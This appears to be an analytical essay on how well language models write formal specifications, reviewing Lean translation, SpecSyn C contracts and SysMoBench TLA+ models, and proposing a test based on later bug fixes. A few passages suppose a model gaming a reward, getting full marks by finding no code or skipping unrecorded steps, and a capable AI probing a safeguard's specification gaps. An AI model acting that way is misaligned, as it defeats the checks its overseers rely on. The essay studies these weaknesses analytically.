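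An automatic search for the code behind the test found nothing, so the agent had never seen the code that stores the alerts. One component of the score measures how much of the code behind a test the translation covers. It gives full marks when the search finds no code, which happened for 40.3% of the problems. If a developer used this score as a reward and let the model do the search, the model could get full marks on that component by finding nothing.

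In 41% of the problems, the Lean version of the program is only a placeholder, so the theorem is about a function whose definition Lean doesn't have. Dougherty and colleagues consider a theorem a reasonable exercise even if it differs from the original test. AlphaProof's developers likewise accepted mistranslated mathematics, which makes sense for training a prover. But accepting such theorems also means that a larger benchmark of this kind would add little evidence about specification writing.

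### Between the specification and the world

Ordinary software also depends on databases, networks and clocks. The agents represented these in Lean as unknown operations, and the theorem has to hold whatever those operations do. Dougherty and colleagues acknowledge that some requirements can't be expressed this way. A test that a response arrives within 100 milliseconds has no meaningful Lean version, because the translation leaves out real time.

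The same problem affects proposals to make AI safe through formal verification. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

Suppose a laboratory's DNA synthesizer comes with a proof that its software never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. The laboratory's real aim is to keep the machine from ever helping to cause an epidemic. A newly designed pathogen isn't on the list, and someone who tampers with the hardware can bypass the software. In both cases the machine can do harm even though the theorem is still true.

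Critics of formal verification for AI safety argue that cases like this are typical. The specification would have to define harm to express the laboratory's real aim, and a proof would then need a model of what any given sequence does in a human body. No such model exists. Defenders reply that the specification doesn't have to define harm. "Never make a listed sequence" is precise, and a machine that obeys this rule is safer than one that doesn't, as long as nobody relies on the rule as the only safeguard.

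The defenders' reply convincingly supports a narrow claim about the machine's software, but not the claim that the machine is safe. Better translation can't close this gap, because a model could formalize "never make a listed sequence" perfectly, pass every test written in terms of sequences, and still leave out the new pathogen. The gap is much smaller for memory safety because engineers build computer memory to behave like the model used in the proof, while nobody designed human biology to match a formal model.

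A gap in a specification matters more when someone is looking for it. In ordinary use, a case that the specification omits may never come up. An attacker would search for one, and a capable AI system that the safeguard is meant to restrain might too.

### Feedback from callers and repeated use

Mathematicians find many bad definitions by using them. A wrong definition may make a known theorem impossible to prove or a hard one suspiciously easy, as the faulty definition of polynomials with odd coefficients did in *Formal Conjectures*. If each theorem that used a wrong definition had an independent 5% chance of exposing the mistake, the chance that at least one of 50 theorems would expose it would be about 92%.

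A program's specification may be used only once. Wayne, in *Using Formal Methods*, points out that a specification is usually separate from the code, which doesn't depend on it. He considers this an advantage because a team can try writing one without adding a maintenance burden. But it also means the program keeps running when the specification is wrong, so the team may never notice the error.

The newsletter *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* says that keeping a specification and its code synchronized takes too much work in most cases. Davis's *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* describes the same difficulty at the database company, which experimented in 2020 with testing two products against their formal specifications.

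In a large verified program, however, functions call one another, and each call tests a specification. A caller's proof may fail if the called function's contract (its precondition and postcondition) is too weak, but if the contract is too strict, the function's own code can't meet it. A lemma in a long proof is similar, since it must be strong enough to support later steps and still be provable.

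If a system has 1,000 functions and outside users call only 20 of them directly, people have to say what they want only from those 20. The code that calls the other 980 provides some feedback on their contracts. In that respect, a large system could be easier to specify, per function, than a collection of unrelated small functions.

This feedback won't expose a weak `Max` specification if the caller needs only a lower bound on the maximum. It can also miss a mistake that two functions share, such as treating an amount in cents as dollars. Its most important limit is that inner specifications only have to be strong enough to prove the outermost contracts. If a whole program only has to return a number of at least 0, the specifications of its inner functions can be weak too.

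Sharing definitions between projects would add feedback, but programmers share less formal material than mathematicians do. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* counts dozens of incompatible formalizations of the C language alone. People who use one may not notice a mistake in another. Galois calls for common foundations on which proofs from different tools could build, and repeated use of these foundations would expose errors. This would improve the description of C, but not a team's account of what its program is for.

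### Contracts for C programs

*SpecSyn* describes a system that takes a C program and some target properties, written as assertions in the code. The system processes each function before its callers, so that the function's contract is available when the system reaches them. For each function, a language model writes a contract and any loop invariants, and a verifier rejects the ones it can't prove. The system then deliberately changes the code. If the contract rejects fewer than 75% of the changed versions, the model has to strengthen it, for up to five rounds.

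The main experiment used 50 C files averaging 456 lines, seven of them longer than 1,000. With GPT-5 as the language model, the verifier accepted 96.7% of the generated clauses, and these covered 75.9% of the clauses in the reference specifications. Without the strengthening step, coverage fell to 63.3%.

A longer file was not always harder. Coverage was 96% for a 1,323-line file of vector and matrix operations, but only 42% for a 1,741-line file from a drone controller.

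A second experiment tested whether the generated contracts were strong enough to prove the target properties. The table compares SpecSyn with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and with Preguss, a system designed to rule out runtime errors.

| Target properties | Number | SpecSyn | Codex | Preguss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results, based on documentation and tests | 608 | 560 (92%) | 475 (78%) | 85 (14%) |
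| No runtime errors | 544 | 324 (60%) | 287 (53%) | 337 (62%) |
| Small benchmark programs, averaging 28 lines | 269 | 138 (51%) | 121 (45%) | 88 (33%) |

SpecSyn did worst on the shortest programs, whose proofs depend mainly on finding difficult loop invariants. The groups of programs differ in more than length, but the results are evidence that performance does not have to collapse on programs longer than a textbook function.

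These experiments test proof and only one part of specification writing, which is finding contracts that help prove a given target. That is close to finding lemmas for a given theorem. Three doctoral students wrote the targets in the first row, and the other targets came from existing collections. The same students drafted most of the reference specifications from the code, so the coverage figure measures how well the contracts describe the program, not whether the program does what its users want.

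The researchers also chose code that suited the method. They left out functions that depend on the operating system, and whole repositories if the specification language couldn't adequately describe more than 80% of the code. These criteria would have excluded most of the difficult systems in Galois's argument.

### Models checked against running systems

Some faults appear only when several threads or computers act at once, and a contract for a single function can't describe them. Engineers often model concurrent systems in a specification language called TLA+. A TLA+ model lists a system's variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them. A program called a model checker then explores the states those steps can reach.

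Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested whether language models can write TLA+ models of eleven real systems from their source code. Each model goes through four checks:

1. **Syntax:** it must be valid TLA+.
2. **Runtime:** the model checker must be able to execute its steps.
3. **Conformance:** the researchers run the real system, record what it does, and check that the model permits the recorded steps.
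4. **Invariants:** the model must satisfy properties that people wrote for the system, such as that two threads never hold the same lock.

Conformance and invariants catch opposite mistakes. A model that permits every possible step would conform to any recording but violate the invariants, while a model that permits no steps would satisfy the invariant that two threads never hold the same lock but wouldn't conform to the recordings. The two checks resemble Lahiri's pair of measures, with recordings in place of correct test cases.

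The table shows the best of five runs with Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models in the study. A spinlock is a lock that a waiting thread repeatedly tries to take. Etcd is a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several servers in agreement.

| System | Lines of code | Method | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock | 213 | Write the model directly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
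| Etcd Raft | 2,159 | Write the model directly | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Etcd Raft | 2,159 | Translate the code statement by statement | 67% | 15% | 92% |

On Etcd, none of the other three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) reached the conformance check. The high invariant scores are less impressive than they look, because a specification whose steps mostly don't run has fewer chances to violate an invariant.

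The benchmark's developers later tested newer models. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* reports that the leading ones produce nearly perfect syntax but average about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Models often reproduce a textbook version of the protocol. When the developers asked Claude for a specification of Etcd's Raft code, it wrote one that closely followed the appendix of the original Raft paper.

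Claude Sonnet made two such mistakes about ZooKeeper, a system in which servers elect a leader. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude's model kept both. In the model, a server also ignored any message from a later election round than its own, whereas a real server moves to the later round and then processes the message. The first mistake lets the model reach states that the real system never enters, and the second prevents it from reaching states that occur in every election. A textbook model of ZooKeeper and a model of the real code both look reasonable to a reader, so only a comparison with the running system shows which is accurate.

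Tools seem to matter as much here as they did for small functions. The same team's agent, Specula, gets full scores for conformance and invariants on all the current tasks. In *Specula* (2026), the agent used Claude Opus 4.8 to check 48 open-source systems, including the database MongoDB, and found 249 bugs. Every bug could be reproduced in the real code, so none was merely an error in a model. This is strong evidence that machine-written models of large systems can be useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the models missed.

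SysMoBench tests specification writing without requiring proofs, but each specification is a model that must match the existing code. Cheng and colleagues note that such a model doesn't necessarily capture what the design requires. People also did much of the work in advance by listing which steps each model must include, which it should leave out, and which invariants must hold. Adding Etcd to the benchmark took one researcher four days. At $100 an hour, that is about $3,200 for one system, compared with about $250 for SpecRL's tests for 5,002 small programs.

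Recordings have gaps too. In one run, a step of a lock called RwMutex never occurred, so the conformance check could not test it. A model trained on this reward could get that step wrong without losing any credit.

### What a large-scale test would measure

A convincing test needs evidence of what people wanted from a large system, and that evidence must come from outside its current code. Later bug fixes could provide it. Researchers would take a copy of a project from a date after the language model's training data ends, and have the model write specifications from the documentation and code. The model could also question a maintainer. To use the later fixes as evidence, two maintainers would first separate corrections from changes of plan. For each correction, the specification should forbid the old behaviour and permit the new behaviour.

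| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Share of later-corrected faults that the specification forbids | Whether it is too weak |
| Share of accepted behaviour that it forbids | Whether it is too strict |
| Share of undecided cases that the model raises with the maintainer | Whether it notices that no intention exists yet |
| Share of reported failures that the specification has no terms to describe | How large the gap is between specification and world |
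| Hours of human work at the start and after each new release | Whether the specification remains affordable as the system changes |

Researchers could score the first two measures by running the specification on recorded behaviour, so that a better prover wouldn't raise the score. The test should include small functions, large components and whole systems from the same projects, to separate the effect of size from that of subject matter. Researchers could also run it on copies of a model with and without extra proof training, to see whether any benefit of that training extends beyond small functions.

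The number of faults needed is manageable. If specifications forbid 80% of later-corrected faults in small functions but only 65% in large components, the researchers would need about 140 faults from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would need more if many of the faults came from the same project.
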